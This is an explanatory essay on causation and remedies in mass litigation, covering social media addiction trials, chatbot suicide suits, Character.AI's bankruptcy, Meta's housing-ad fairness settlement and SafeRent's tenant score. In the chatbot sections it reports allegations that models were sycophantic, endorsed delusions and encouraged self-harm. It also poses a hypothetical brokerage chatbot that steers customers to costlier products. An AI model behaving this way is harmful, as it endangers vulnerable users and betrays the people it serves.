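Mekelburg's *Social Media Giants Lose Challenge to Experts Testifying on Harm* reports that the social media companies lost their challenge to the plaintiffs' experts. The ruling let the plaintiffs present their theory to a jury but did not establish that social media causes depression. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) argues that experts keep rejecting the plaintiffs' theory. That criticism belongs before the jury, since Judge Kuhl had no power to settle a scientific dispute.

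The companies also objected that the experts had not separated harm caused by the platforms' design from harm caused by other people's posts. Section 230, a federal law, protects online services from liability for such posts, but Kuhl held that a company can still be liable if its platform's negligent design was a "substantial factor" in the injury. In November 2025 the Los Angeles Superior Court (2025) rejected another version of this argument, which Meta had raised before the first trial.

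This objection is stronger statistically than legally. A study that compares heavy users with light ones measures the effect of the whole platform, including the posts. If heavy use doubles the risk of an illness and the design causes half of the extra cases, the design accounts for only 25% of all cases among heavy users. A company could measure the effect of one feature, such as autoplay, by switching it off for a random half of its users. Technology companies routinely run experiments like this, so their own records may be better evidence than the published research.

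In the federal litigation, Gonzalez Rogers in March excluded three opinions from two defense experts who would have testified that social media isn't harmful for children, according to Daily Journal's *Defense experts barred in federal social media addiction trial* (2026). She was preparing for a test trial, then set for June, of claims by Kentucky's Breathitt County School District, which says it had to spend money to combat its students' social media addictions. She had also refused to rule for the companies without a trial, according to Law360 (2026).

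A school district can make better use of group statistics than a student can. If a district spends $1 million treating depressed students and social media caused 17% of the cases, its loss is about $170,000, and it doesn't need to identify those students. But the district still has to connect its spending to the companies' conduct. In the *MDL 3047 First Order re School District Complaint*, Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled out some of the districts' theories because unforeseeable acts by other people had broken the chain of causation.

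### Other causes in one teenager's life

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury reached the country's first verdict in a social media addiction case. It found Meta and Google liable for harm to K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman, and awarded her $6 million. The verdict came a day after one in New Mexico, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that a judge refused in June to overturn the Los Angeles verdict. Meta has appealed.

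In such a trial the jury has to weigh the platform's role against other possible causes of the plaintiff's injury. Daily Journal's *Alternative cause evidence allowed in social media addiction trial* (2026) reports that Kuhl refused to exclude evidence of such causes, including sexual assault. Before a later round of trials, the two sides argued over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*.

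This evidence can be painful for the plaintiffs, but the companies have a legitimate reason to want it, as the example of difficult homes shows. It does not necessarily clear them, because under California's test the app's design has to be a substantial factor in the illness, not the only one. For example, a girl who becomes depressed after an assault might have recovered within months if an app had not kept her awake every night.

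Kuhl also asked whether users could testify that social media had distressed them even if she excluded the general causation experts, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Social Media Judge Eyes Users' Authority to Testify on Distress*. In federal litigation over the cholesterol drug Lipitor, a court excluded such experts, did not let plaintiffs testify that the drug had caused their diabetes, and ruled for Pfizer, the drug's maker. Patients can't feel a drug causing diabetes, but a teenager can describe how she felt after reading cruel comments or waking to notifications. Her testimony is good evidence of short-term distress but much weaker evidence of what caused a lasting illness.

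### Why a few test trials are a poor sample

The law professor Eric Goldman told Bansal that test trials are meant to show whether the plaintiffs' claims are likely to succeed in the other cases, and how much each case is worth. The parties can use this information to settle. The verdict in K.G.M.'s case does not bind the thousands of other plaintiffs or decide what caused their injuries.

Her $6 million verdict alone is no basis for valuing 3,000 cases at $18 billion. The parties would learn little even from ten randomly chosen trials. If the plaintiffs won five, the 95% confidence interval for their true success rate would run from about 19% to 81%. The average award would be even harder to estimate, because one enormous verdict can dominate it. In 2005 a Texas jury awarded $253 million in the first trial over the painkiller Vioxx. An appeals court later overturned that verdict, and the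 drug's maker, Merck, won most of the trials that followed.

Test cases are rarely chosen at random. Lawyers often help choose them, and each side has reason to favor cases it expects to win. Plaintiffs' lawyers may pick a healthy teenager who fell ill soon after joining a platform, while the companies may pick one with a long psychiatric history. If each side picks half the cases, the result is a mixture of extremes that may not resemble the typical case. A judge could avoid this by grouping the cases by age and injury and drawing some at random from each group.

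When a lawyer for two plaintiffs asked for a joint trial, a Meta lawyer objected that theirs were "fundamentally different cases", according to Law360's *Social Media Cos. Fight Bid To Merge 2 Bellwether Trials In LA*. If the two cases differ that much, a verdict in either is a poor guide to the value of thousands of others.

Settlements reduce the sample further. A 15-year-old from Florida settled with YouTube, TikTok and Snap, then dropped his claims against Meta without payment in July 2026, days before trial. *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case* (Constantin, 2026) gives his concern about a long trial as one reason. Another trial, covering two teenagers, ended on November 2 when Snap, the last remaining defendant, settled. The terms were confidential, so other plaintiffs could not use the amount as a guide.

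Suppose juries would find for the plaintiffs in six of ten test cases. If the companies settle four of those six and the other six cases go to trial, the plaintiffs will win only two of six trials, a success rate of 33% instead of 60%. Plaintiffs who drop weak cases bias the results the other way. A settlement also doesn't show that a company expected to lose. Gregory Dickinson, a law professor, told Bansal that companies are settling even cases they might win, to avoid the risk of a massive verdict.

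The largest settlement resolved claims by states. In August 2026, about a week into a federal trial, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and add safety measures to settle with 47 states (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). The measures include a hard cap on children's daily use and a ban on push notifications during school hours on weekdays. The states accused Meta of hiding its platforms' addictive features and collecting young children's data without their parents' consent. Consumer protection claims like these generally don't require a state to prove that the product made a particular child ill, which is the hardest thing to prove in the private suits.

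An appeals court ruled in August that claims against Meta, Google, TikTok and others could proceed, according to NBC News' *Tech companies to face thousands of lawsuits over social media addiction* (2026).

### What a conversation record adds

Far fewer people have sued over chatbots. In November 2025 lawyers filed seven suits in California on behalf of six adults and one minor, four of whom had died by suicide. According to a Japanese website that records companies' conduct, the suits alleged that OpenAI released its model GPT-4o early despite internal warnings that it was too agreeable and psychologically manipulative. By December 2026 OpenAI faced 33 coordinated suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

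States are suing too. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight suits that state attorneys general filed separately on the same day in October. The suits involve the same outside lawyers and contain long identical passages.

Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that Character.AI, a service on which people talk with invented characters, settled several suits over self-harm and suicide earlier in 2026. One of its users, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in 2024 after a breakdown closely tied to his relationship with one of its characters. The settlements spared the families a trial but left the causation questions undecided.

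Plaintiffs in these cases may have a dated, word-for-word record of the user's conversations with the chatbot. It can show whether the user or the chatbot mentioned suicide first, whether the chatbot urged the user to get help, and how its replies changed as the user became more distressed. Such a record is much more informative about one person than a relative risk.

The record is especially useful when someone was already ill. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT worsened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. OpenAI could argue that his illness would have led to the same crisis anyway. That argument would be weaker if his messages were calm for weeks and grew more delusional only after the chatbot endorsed his beliefs. American law generally lets people recover damages from someone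 who made an existing illness worse, but only for the worsening.

But no record can show what he would have done if the chatbot had replied differently. An expert could try a counterfactual rerun by sending his messages to a safer version of the model, repeating each one because the output varies. If the original version endorses a delusion in 120 of 200 attempts and the safer version in 4 of 200, the design probably explains the reply. However, the expert can test only one reply at a time. The man might have written something else after a different answer, so nobody can replay months of conversation to see how they would have ended.

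The record also leaves out the rest of the person's life. A teenager who tells a chatbot that nobody cares about him may have had a long talk with his sister that evening. Some users hide their intentions by saying they are writing a story, which makes it harder to blame the chatbot for missing a warning.

### Counting users in crisis

In October 2025 OpenAI published an estimate of the share of ChatGPT's users who show signs of suicidal planning. Suppose, in round numbers, that a chatbot has 100 million weekly users and 100,000 of them (0.1%) show such signs.

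Some people plan suicide whether or not they use a chatbot, so the 100,000 is not a count of victims. If the rate is also 0.1% among similar people who don't use it, the relative risk is 1 and the attributable share is zero. If their rate is 0.05%, the relative risk is 2, but that would not prove that the chatbot caused harm. People in distress may turn to a chatbot because they have nobody else to talk to, which would raise the rate among users without the chatbot hurting anyone. The comparison is also difficult because the company would be counting signs of suicidal planning in private conversations, while the rate for everyone else would probably come from a survey.

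Such a figure is better evidence of what the company knew. A company that finds 100,000 users in apparent crisis each week cannot easily claim it had no reason to prepare for them. The figure also helps estimate how many people the company's failures affect. If 5% of those users receive a reply that breaks the company's own safety rules, that is 5,000 people a week.

An expert could measure harm by comparing users of different versions of a model. For example, OpenAI withdrew an excessively agreeable update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it in April 2025. If signs of crisis among users rose while the update was live and fell after OpenAI withdrew it, that would be some evidence of an effect, though such a short period could not reveal harm that develops more slowly.

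Serious injuries are so rare that even a very large comparison may be inconclusive. Suppose a million vulnerable users happened to get one version of a chatbot and a million similar users got another, and researchers later learned of 100 suicide attempts in the first group and 130 in the second. Luck alone would produce a gap at least that large almost 5% of the time. The relative risk is 1.3, so the attributable share is 23%. Someone injured while using the second version would need her conversation record, or other evidence about her own case, to raise that figure above 50%.

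### How companies settle thousands of claims

Companies often settle a mass tort with a grid that sets the payment for each claim by the type of injury and the strength of the evidence. A simple grid for chatbot injuries might look like this:

| Feature of the claim | Effect on points |
|---|---|
| Death | 1,000 points |
| Hospital treatment | 300 points |
| Diagnosis without hospital treatment | 100 points |
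| Conversations show the chatbot encouraging self-harm | Multiply by 1.5 |
| Serious mental illness before using the chatbot | Multiply by 0.5 |

A family whose son died after the chatbot encouraged him would get 1,500 points. A woman who went to hospital but had been seriously ill before would get 150. If the company pays $90 million and all claims total 300,000 points, each point is worth $300, so the family receives $450,000 and the woman $45,000.

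The multipliers partly discount for doubt about causation, which is similar to paying claimants according to the probability that they were harmed. Nobody can check the multipliers' accuracy without a good sample of trials, so a settlement grid built on a few hand-picked verdicts may misprice whole categories of claims. But each plaintiff can usually refuse the offer and continue alone, unlike the claimants in the Marcos case.

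That freedom worries companies, because people with strong claims might refuse while those with weak ones accept. Many settlements therefore set a participation threshold. Merck agreed in 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle claims over Vioxx, but it could withdraw if fewer than 85% of eligible plaintiffs joined. Nearly all did. The deal was controversial because participating lawyers had to recommend it to every eligible client, even though the grid might suit some clients much better than others.

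A class settlement would bind everyone who did not opt out, including people who had never hired a lawyer. The Supreme Court made such settlements much harder in two asbestos cases. In *Amchem Products v. Windsor* (1997), companies and lawyers had negotiated a settlement for a vast group of people exposed to asbestos, many of whom were not yet ill. The Court rejected the class because its members' exposures and illnesses differed too much for the questions they shared to outweigh the individual ones. Also, the same representatives could not fairly bargain for both sick people, who needed generous payments immediately, and healthy people, who needed the money to last until they became ill.

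A class of social media users would have a similar conflict. A 19-year-old with a documented eating disorder would want payment now, while a 12-year-old who might become ill later would want money set aside for future claims. Separate representatives for the two groups could reduce this conflict, but specific causation would still have to be decided for each user.

In *Ortiz v. Fibreboard* (1999), class members could not opt out. The lawyers justified this by arguing that there was only a limited fund, too small to pay everyone in full. The Court refused to accept a limit that came largely from the settlement itself, under which the asbestos company Fibreboard would have kept almost all of its wealth. A company that cannot pay its claims can go to bankruptcy court, where its creditors have more protection.

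### What becomes of claims and chats in a bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. A bankruptcy filing generally pauses lawsuits against the company. According to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), Character.AI is seeking to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims. The buyer would run the platform without taking on the old company's debts to injured users, who would have to seek payment from the sale proceeds.

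On December 2, Character.ai named the winning bidders for its assets in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a new company backed by an investment firm, offered over $32 million for the consumer platform, including its AI models. Of that, $24.7 million is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney offered $20 million for other assets, including a license to some of the company's intellectual property. The court has scheduled a hearing on both sales for December 7 and 8.

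In a bankruptcy, secured lenders and the costs of the proceedings are usually paid before injury claims. Suppose $30 million remained for ordinary creditors with valid claims of $300 million. Each would get ten cents on the dollar, so a family with a $3 million claim would receive $300,000, even with conclusive proof of causation. The family might recover more from another defendant, such as an investor or business partner that shared responsibility for the product. The Supreme Court held in the 2024 Purdue Pharma case that a bankruptcy plan cannot release other parties from such claims without the claimants' consent.

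People who have not yet linked their illness to the chatbot are in a worse position, because they may miss the court's deadline for claims. A sale of the company's assets does not always bar their claims. In 2016 an appeals court let some owners of General Motors cars with faulty ignition switches sue the company that had bought GM's business, because they had not received proper notice of the sale. But a teenager who became ill gradually might struggle to show that she already had a claim at the time of the sale, or that the company should have notified her.

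The platform's users also have an interest in who gets their conversations. State attorneys general say the data includes chats from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of which belong to minors. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that the states and a Justice Department official asked for a privacy ombudsman to advise the court, and that the judge encouraged but did not require the company to consider one. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an early version of the sale contract left out all nine of the states' conditions on user data. In November, 42 attorneys general moved to block the sale.

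Jones (2026) argues in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* that the court should pause the sale until it knows how Character.AI built its models and whether it had a right to the data. Character.AI says it is not selling to a data buyer, because the new owner needs the chats to keep people's accounts usable. That is a fair reason to transfer an active user's history, but a weaker one for someone who left years ago.

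The company also says that it will not transfer the accounts or data of users under 18. This protects their privacy from the buyer, but the records that their injury claims may depend on would stay with a company that is selling its business. If nobody pays to preserve those records, families who sue later could lose their best evidence of specific causation. The court could prevent this by having a neutral custodian keep the chats sealed and release them only to the user, the family or a court that needs them for a claim.

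## Settlements that change the system: Meta's housing advertisements and SafeRent's tenant scores

The settlements over social media and chatbots mostly pay people who know they were hurt. A renter who never saw an apartment ad doesn't know what she missed, so she is unlikely to sue or claim a payment. Two American housing cases ended in settlements that changed the systems. Meta agreed to change how its software decides who sees housing ads. SafeRent, which scores rental applicants, agreed to keep its score out of reports on applicants who use housing vouchers.

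### The case against Meta's ad software

The Fair Housing Act forbids discrimination in housing and housing advertisements. The US Justice Department sued Meta on June 21, 2022, and filed a settlement the same day. The case was the department's first on algorithmic discrimination under the Act, according to its *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms*.

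The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc* lists three allegations: that Meta encouraged advertisers to include or exclude people by protected traits such as race; that it built a "lookalike" tool that used those traits, among other things, to find people similar to an advertiser's existing customers; and that its delivery algorithms relied partly on those traits to decide which of the targeted people would see the ad. Meta denied wrongdoing.

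Meta could deal with the first two complaints by removing options. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), it had to remove protected traits from the targeting menu for housing ads and stop offering the lookalike tool for them. It also paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the most the Act then allowed. Delivery was harder to fix because Meta still has to choose who sees each ad. If it favors people likely to click, one group can see an ad far more than another, even though the landlord wanted to reach everyone. Meta therefore agreed to build a Variance Reduction System and meet numerical targets for it.

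### How the system measures and corrects a skewed audience

The system starts with the eligible audience, which is everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. It weights these people by how many ads they saw. Suppose 500 eligible men saw 10 ads each and 500 eligible women saw 30 each. Women account for 15,000 of the 20,000 impressions (showings of an ad), so the baseline is 75% women, although only half the users are women.

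The system then compares the baseline with each group's share of the housing ad's own impressions:

variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |baseline share − actual share|

If the baseline is 50% women and 60% of the ad's impressions go to women, women are 10 percentage points above the baseline and men are 10 points below it. The variance is half the sum of those two gaps, or 10%. That is the share of impressions Meta would have to move from women to men to match the baseline.

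Meta makes the correction in the auction that it runs each time it has space for an ad. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula for an ad's value in the auction:

total value = bid × estimated chance that the user acts on the ad + quality score

Suppose a landlord's ad has a bid of 2, a 5% chance of a click and a quality score of 0.02. Its value is 2 × 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.12, and it loses to a rival ad worth 0.13. If men have seen too little of the landlord's ad, the system might multiply the bid by 1.3 when it expects this to narrow the gap. The value rises to 0.15 and the ad wins. The part of the system that adjusts bids doesn't receive any individual's sex or race. It uses a general summary of the user and the latest measurement of variance.

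### Estimating race without recording it

Meta takes users' sex from their profiles, but it does not keep their race in its user database. It estimates race from surname and ZIP code, using a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. To simplify, suppose there are only two groups. Of the people with a certain surname, 40% are Black and 60% are white, and a Black person is twice as likely as a white person to live in the user's area. The probability that the user is Black is

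(0.4 × 2) / (0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1) ≈ 57%

Meta uses a 50% cutoff, so it would count this user as Black, with a 43% chance of being wrong. Many such mistakes cancel out in the totals. But the method tends to miss Black people who live in mostly white areas, and the ads they see may well differ from those shown to Black people elsewhere.

Meta adds random noise to the totals for each group so that nobody can infer any one person's race from them. It also makes no estimate when an ad's audience has fewer than ten people.

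Guidehouse, the consulting firm that reviews Meta's results, examined these choices in its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024). In a test on invented data, raising the cutoff to 60% changed the share of ads within the 10% variance limit by about two percentage points. Guidehouse considered Meta's cutoff reasonable because researchers and regulators commonly use it.

### The targets and the results

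In a letter to the court, the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) set out the targets it had agreed with Meta. Each target is the percentage of housing ads that must stay within a given variance. The table shows the targets for ads with more than 1,000 impressions, which make up the vast majority, and the results Guidehouse verified for May to August 2024.

| Variance limit | By April 30, 2023 | By August 31, 2023 | From December 31, 2023 | Result, May–August 2024 |
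|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% or less | 82.6% | 87.2% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% or less | 73.2% | 79.1% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% or less | 72.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% or less | 54.3% | 57.5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

A second, slightly lower set of targets covers all ads with at least 300 impressions, and Meta met those too. Ads with fewer impressions have no target.

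Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer and pays its fees, with the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse recalculated the variance of each ad from totals that Meta supplied, and its percentages matched Meta's exactly. The match shows that Meta did the final arithmetic correctly, but not that the totals were right. To test the earlier steps, Guidehouse invented 10 million users and 10,000 ads, then compared Meta's sampling and race estimates with its own. This was a useful check on the method, but Guidehouse had no records of real individual users and, as Imana and colleagues point out, did not run test ads.

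Sampling is another source of error. Meta aims to estimate each baseline from 6,000 users, which gives a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points, or somewhat more because of the weighting. Guidehouse regards 385 users as enough because that gives the conventional margin of 5 points, but this is too wide for deciding whether an ad's variance is below 5%. Very few ads had samples that small, and Meta still met every target when Guidehouse counted the ads with inadequate samples as failures.

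### What an ad within the limits can hide

An ad can meet the 10% limit and still largely exclude a small group. Suppose the baseline is 60% white, 15% Black and 25% everyone else, and the ad's impressions are 70% white, 5% Black and 25% everyone else. The variance is 10%, so the ad passes, although Black users' share of impressions is a third of their baseline share. Relative to the baseline, they saw the ad at about 29% of the rate for white users, far below the four-fifths (80%) benchmark from employment cases. The ad would fail the 5% limit, but the targets allow 39% of the larger ads to exceed that limit for race.

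The metric also counts impressions instead of people. In an example from Imana and colleagues, 100 men see an ad once each and one woman sees it 100 times. The impressions are split evenly between men and women, so the variance is zero if the baseline is also even. A limit based on the number of different people who saw the ad would reveal the disparity.

Every ad above the minimum size counts equally towards the targets, whether it has 2,000 impressions or 2 million. Imana and colleagues used 32,867 political ads to estimate how much this could matter. The largest 19% of them, the share allowed to exceed the 10% limit for race, had 78.9% of all impressions. On this estimate, Meta could meet the target even if the ads with most of the impressions exceeded the limit, but they did not find that Meta neglected large ads. Guidehouse could easily check whether it does, because Meta already gives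 it the number of impressions for each ad.

The Justice Department's complaint alleged discrimination based on seven characteristics, including disability, religion and having children, but the targets cover only sex and estimated race. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, notes that the targets also miss discrimination against combinations of groups. An ad shown only to Black men and white women could be balanced by race and by sex even though no Black woman sees it.

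### A test by outsiders

Guidehouse compared Meta's results with the targets, but this does not show how the ads would have performed without the system. Imana and colleagues tested this by buying 36 pairs of ads. The two ads in each pair were identical except that the researchers labeled one as a housing ad, which switches the system on. They used ads for things such as golf, a hair product and university courses, because Meta can reject a real housing ad that lacks the label. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget and targeted a list of North Carolina voters balanced by race and sex.

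All 18 ads that tested race had a variance above 10% with the system off and below 10% with it on. For sex, 15 of 18 were already below 5% with the system off. The researchers could not see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it by averaging the results of the ads with the system on. Those ads would therefore look close to the baseline almost automatically, even if the estimate were wrong. But with the system on, ads for very different products reached similar audiences, which is good evidence that the system has a real effect.

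With Meta's system on, ads reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12.02%. In four of six comparisons using the hair-product ad, the gap between the two groups narrowed, but both groups saw less of the ad. These were small, one-day campaigns, so the loss of reach and the added cost could be quite different for a large housing campaign. The researchers also tried splitting an ad's budget between groups, which reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system did. This suggests that the extra cost comes from Meta's design rather than from making ad delivery fairer.

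The test also gives some idea of how much the enforceable targets mattered. Meta announced in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) that it would extend the system to job and credit ads, which the settlement did not require. When Imana and colleagues labeled the hair-product ad as housing, about 43% to 44% of its audience was Black. With a job or credit label the figure was 55% to 60%, not far below the 60% to 65% with no label. They tested only one ad on three audiences, but the pattern is what one would expect if Meta applied a looser standard where no target was enforceable.

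### When supervision was due to end

Under the settlement, both the targets and the court's supervision were due to end on June 27, 2026. As of November 2025, the court record showed no sign of an early end. The settlement did not require Meta to keep the system running after that date. Meta could have kept it voluntarily, as it did with job and credit ads, but it would then have been free to loosen the limits.

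Public updates had stopped well before then. Meta had to report every four months, but the U.S. Department of Justice's web page on the case lists only five reviews, the last covering the period to August 2024. In January 2026, the department's *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.'s Compliance With Settlement Agreement To Address Discrimination* was still dated January 24, 2025. The reviewer may well have kept reporting to the department, as the settlement required. But the settlement did not require anyone to publish the reports, so a renter could not learn from those pages whether Meta had met its targets in the final two years.

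### A tenant score that ignored who pays the rent

Mary Louis and Monica Douglas sued SafeRent in Massachusetts in May 2022. Landlords use the company's SafeRent Score to help decide whether to accept an applicant. According to Cohen Milstein, one of the firms that represented the renters, the score does not account for housing vouchers, through which public housing authorities pay landlords an average of more than 73% of the rent. Landlords cannot adjust the score to allow for a voucher.

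If an apartment rents for $2,000 a month, a voucher at that average rate covers $1,460 and the tenant pays $540. A history of unpaid debts may be a reasonable warning that someone will struggle to pay $2,000, but it is a much weaker warning that they will struggle to pay $540.

The renters alleged that the score had a disparate impact on Black and Hispanic applicants who used vouchers. An Associated Press report on Cohen Milstein's website attributes the alleged impact to lower median credit scores, a result of historical inequities. The renters also alleged discrimination based on source of income, which Massachusetts law forbids.

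SafeRent asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it only supplied a report and that landlords made the decisions. Workday later made a similar argument about employers. ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement* reports that the Justice Department filed a statement supporting the renters, arguing that the algorithm still plays a role in access to housing. In July 2023 the judge largely refused to dismiss the case, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *Louis et al v. Saferent Solutions, LLC et al*.

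SafeRent's argument was weaker than Workday's in one respect, because SafeRent's reports could include a recommendation to accept or decline the applicant. But at this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that the score harmed Black and Hispanic renters. The case ended before the plaintiffs had to prove that at trial.

### The payment and the limits on scoring

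Judge Angel Kelley gave preliminary approval to a $2.275 million settlement on April 25, 2024, according to Greater Boston Legal Services (2024), which represented the renters. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Final Approval Order* (2024), issued on November 20, certified two classes for the settlement only. Both were made up of voucher users who had lost a home because of their score, and one was limited to Black and Hispanic voucher users. Claimants had to verify that they had held a voucher. The order describes no attempt to work out who would have got the apartment with a fairer score, a question that could have made it hard to certify a class for trial.

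Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent’s $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024) describes the main restriction, which lasts five years. A landlord who wants a score must first certify that the applicant does not currently have a publicly funded voucher. Without that certification, SafeRent must leave out both the score and any recommendation based on it.

This restriction removes the score from the decisions where it made the least sense, but it depends on landlords to certify honestly. It doesn't help Black and Hispanic renters without vouchers, whose lower credit scores may count against them in the same way. It also applies only to SafeRent's reports, so a landlord could still check a voucher holder's credit history and turn her down.

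If SafeRent develops a new screening score, an outside party must validate it. How much this helps will depend on what the validator measures. Suppose 1,000 applicants get a low score. Of the 900 without vouchers, 180 would fall behind on the rent, and of the 100 with vouchers, only 5 would. The score looks like a useful warning because 18.5% of all low scorers would fall behind, but only 5% of the voucher holders would. A validator who tested only overall accuracy would approve a score with the same fault that led to the lawsuit. A proper validation would test voucher holders separately and compare results by race.

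### Who can enforce the settlements

Only the Justice Department and Meta could take a dispute over Meta's targets to court, so users could not enforce them. If Meta missed the targets for two reporting periods in a row, the department could start a dispute process that required written notice and at least 60 days of talks before it could ask a judge to act. By then, a failure could easily have lasted ten months. The settlement released only the federal government's claims, so users could still bring their own suits, but they would have had trouble finding out which ads they had not been shown.

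The renters' side can bring a dispute with SafeRent back to Kelley's court, which keeps control of the settlement for five years after SafeRent confirms that it has made the changes. But the classes cover only people landlords turned down before the preliminary approval. Someone with a voucher who finds a score in her report in 2026 would probably have to persuade the class's lawyers to act, or sue on her own.

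A single SafeRent report with a forbidden score is enough to reveal a problem. A Meta user could not detect a breach from the ads she saw, because Meta's targets applied only to percentages of ads. The restriction on SafeRent is therefore easier to police, but it does not measure whether more voucher holders find homes. Meta's targets did measure a result, but it was who saw ads rather than who got housing.

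Outsiders could read Meta's formula, its targets and the five published reviews, and could search active housing ads in Meta's public ad library. They could not inspect the underlying data, because the reviewer could share any data Meta designated confidential only with the Justice Department. Kelley's order is public, but it does not require SafeRent to publish figures on how voucher holders fare. A yearly count of applications and acceptances for applicants with and without vouchers would show whether removing the score had helped.

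Neither company admitted liability, and no court found that either system discriminated. Kelley's order bars anyone from using the settlement as evidence that SafeRent did anything wrong. A renter who sues another screening company can cite the 2023 ruling on who may be responsible for a score, but she will need her own statistics to prove that that company's score causes harm.

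## When harm is provable for the group but not for any one person

Statistics on a tenant score might prove that it keeps some Black and Hispanic renters from getting homes, without showing that it did so to any particular renter. Daniel Wilf-Townsend, who described AI's opposing effects on group lawsuits, calls this a probabilistic wrong: a system has clearly harmed some members of a group, but it is difficult or impossible to tell which ones. The lender with 5,000 wrongful rejections posed this problem partly because its records did not separate them from the rest. With some AI systems, even perfect records would not show who was harmed.

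### Why perfect records may not identify the victims

Harm to an individual can be hard to prove partly because several acceptable models can treat the same person differently. Wilf-Townsend imagines a video platform whose moderation software rejects videos by Black creators about 20% more often than similar videos by other people. He adapted the example from *Newman v. Google*, a suit against YouTube that a judge dismissed in 2023. The judge thought it plausible that an algorithm could discriminate this way, but the plaintiffs had failed six times to show that it had happened to them.

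Suppose the software rejects 120 of 1,000 videos by Black creators, and a fair model would reject 100. An expert runs the videos through two fair models, A and B. Each approves 40 of the 120 and rejects 20 that the software had accepted, but the two sets of 40 have only 25 videos in common. So 15 creators look like victims only if the court uses A as its benchmark, and another 15 only if it uses B. Both models are fair to the group, so the court has no good reason to prefer either. The 25 creators whom both models would have approved have a better case, though a third fair model might reject some of them.

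A counterfactual rerun is more convincing when later events reveal the right answer. If a badly designed cancer test missed tumors that a competent one would have caught, biopsies can show which patients had cancer, but no such check exists for a borderline video.

The other reason is that one model may treat the same person differently on each run. New York City's chatbot told a reporter from The Markup that landlords had to accept housing vouchers, but told ten of the reporter's colleagues who asked the same question that landlords did not have to. Even if an expert has the exact model and conversation, a rerun may produce a different answer.

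Repeated runs can still provide evidence about one person. Suppose an expert replays a customer's conversation with a brokerage's chatbot 100 times, and it recommends a costly fund 50 times, while a lawful version recommends it 40 times. If the customer got this recommendation, there is about a 20% chance (10 in 50) that the unlawful design was responsible. For another customer, the counts might be 50 and 5. That gives a 90% chance, and she could win on her own. An expert should therefore try replaying individual conversations before concluding that the harm is provable only for the group. This works best for short conversations, because long ones are hard to replay.

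### What the brokerage would owe

In Wilf-Townsend's version of the brokerage example, the law requires the firm to act in its customers' best interests, but its chatbot favors products that earn the firm more. The chatbot recommends a more expensive product to 5,000 people. Market surveys and expert witnesses show that a lawful chatbot would have recommended it to only 4,000. Nobody can tell which 1,000 customers the chatbot wrongly steered. If each of them lost $1,000, the total harm is $1 million.

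Each of the 5,000 customers who received the recommendation can show only a 20% chance that the firm wronged her, so all of them lose under the "more likely than not" rule. If the law instead makes the firm liable to all of them, it pays $5 million, five times the harm. Under proportional liability, each customer receives her expected loss, which is 20% of $1,000, or $200, and the firm pays $1 million in total, equal to the harm.

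The ordinary rule can also make a company pay too much. Suppose a lawful chatbot would have recommended the product to only 2,000 of the 5,000 customers, so 60% of the recommendations were wrongful. Each customer can show a 60% chance that the company wronged her, so all 5,000 win.

| | 20% wrongly steered | 60% wrongly steered |
|---|---|---|
| Actual harm | $1 million | $3 million |
| Ordinary rule | $0 | $5 million |
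| Liability for any exposure | $5 million | $5 million |
| Proportional liability | $1 million ($200 each) | $3 million ($600 each) |

The jump at 50% distorts the firm's incentives. If 4,000 customers would have received the recommendation anyway, the firm could wrongly steer another 4,000 and owe nothing, because each customer's chance of having been wronged would be exactly 50%. If it wrongly steered one more, it would owe about $8 million. The doubled-risk threshold sets the same cutoff for injury plaintiffs who rely on group statistics.

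### Rosenberg's case for paying by probability

In a 1984 article in the *Harvard Law Review*, the law professor David Rosenberg proposed proportional liability for mass exposure to harmful products. In these cases, experts may be able to show that a chemical caused 20% of the cancers in a population but not which ones. He argued that courts should distribute damages in proportion to the probability of causation, even without individual proof.

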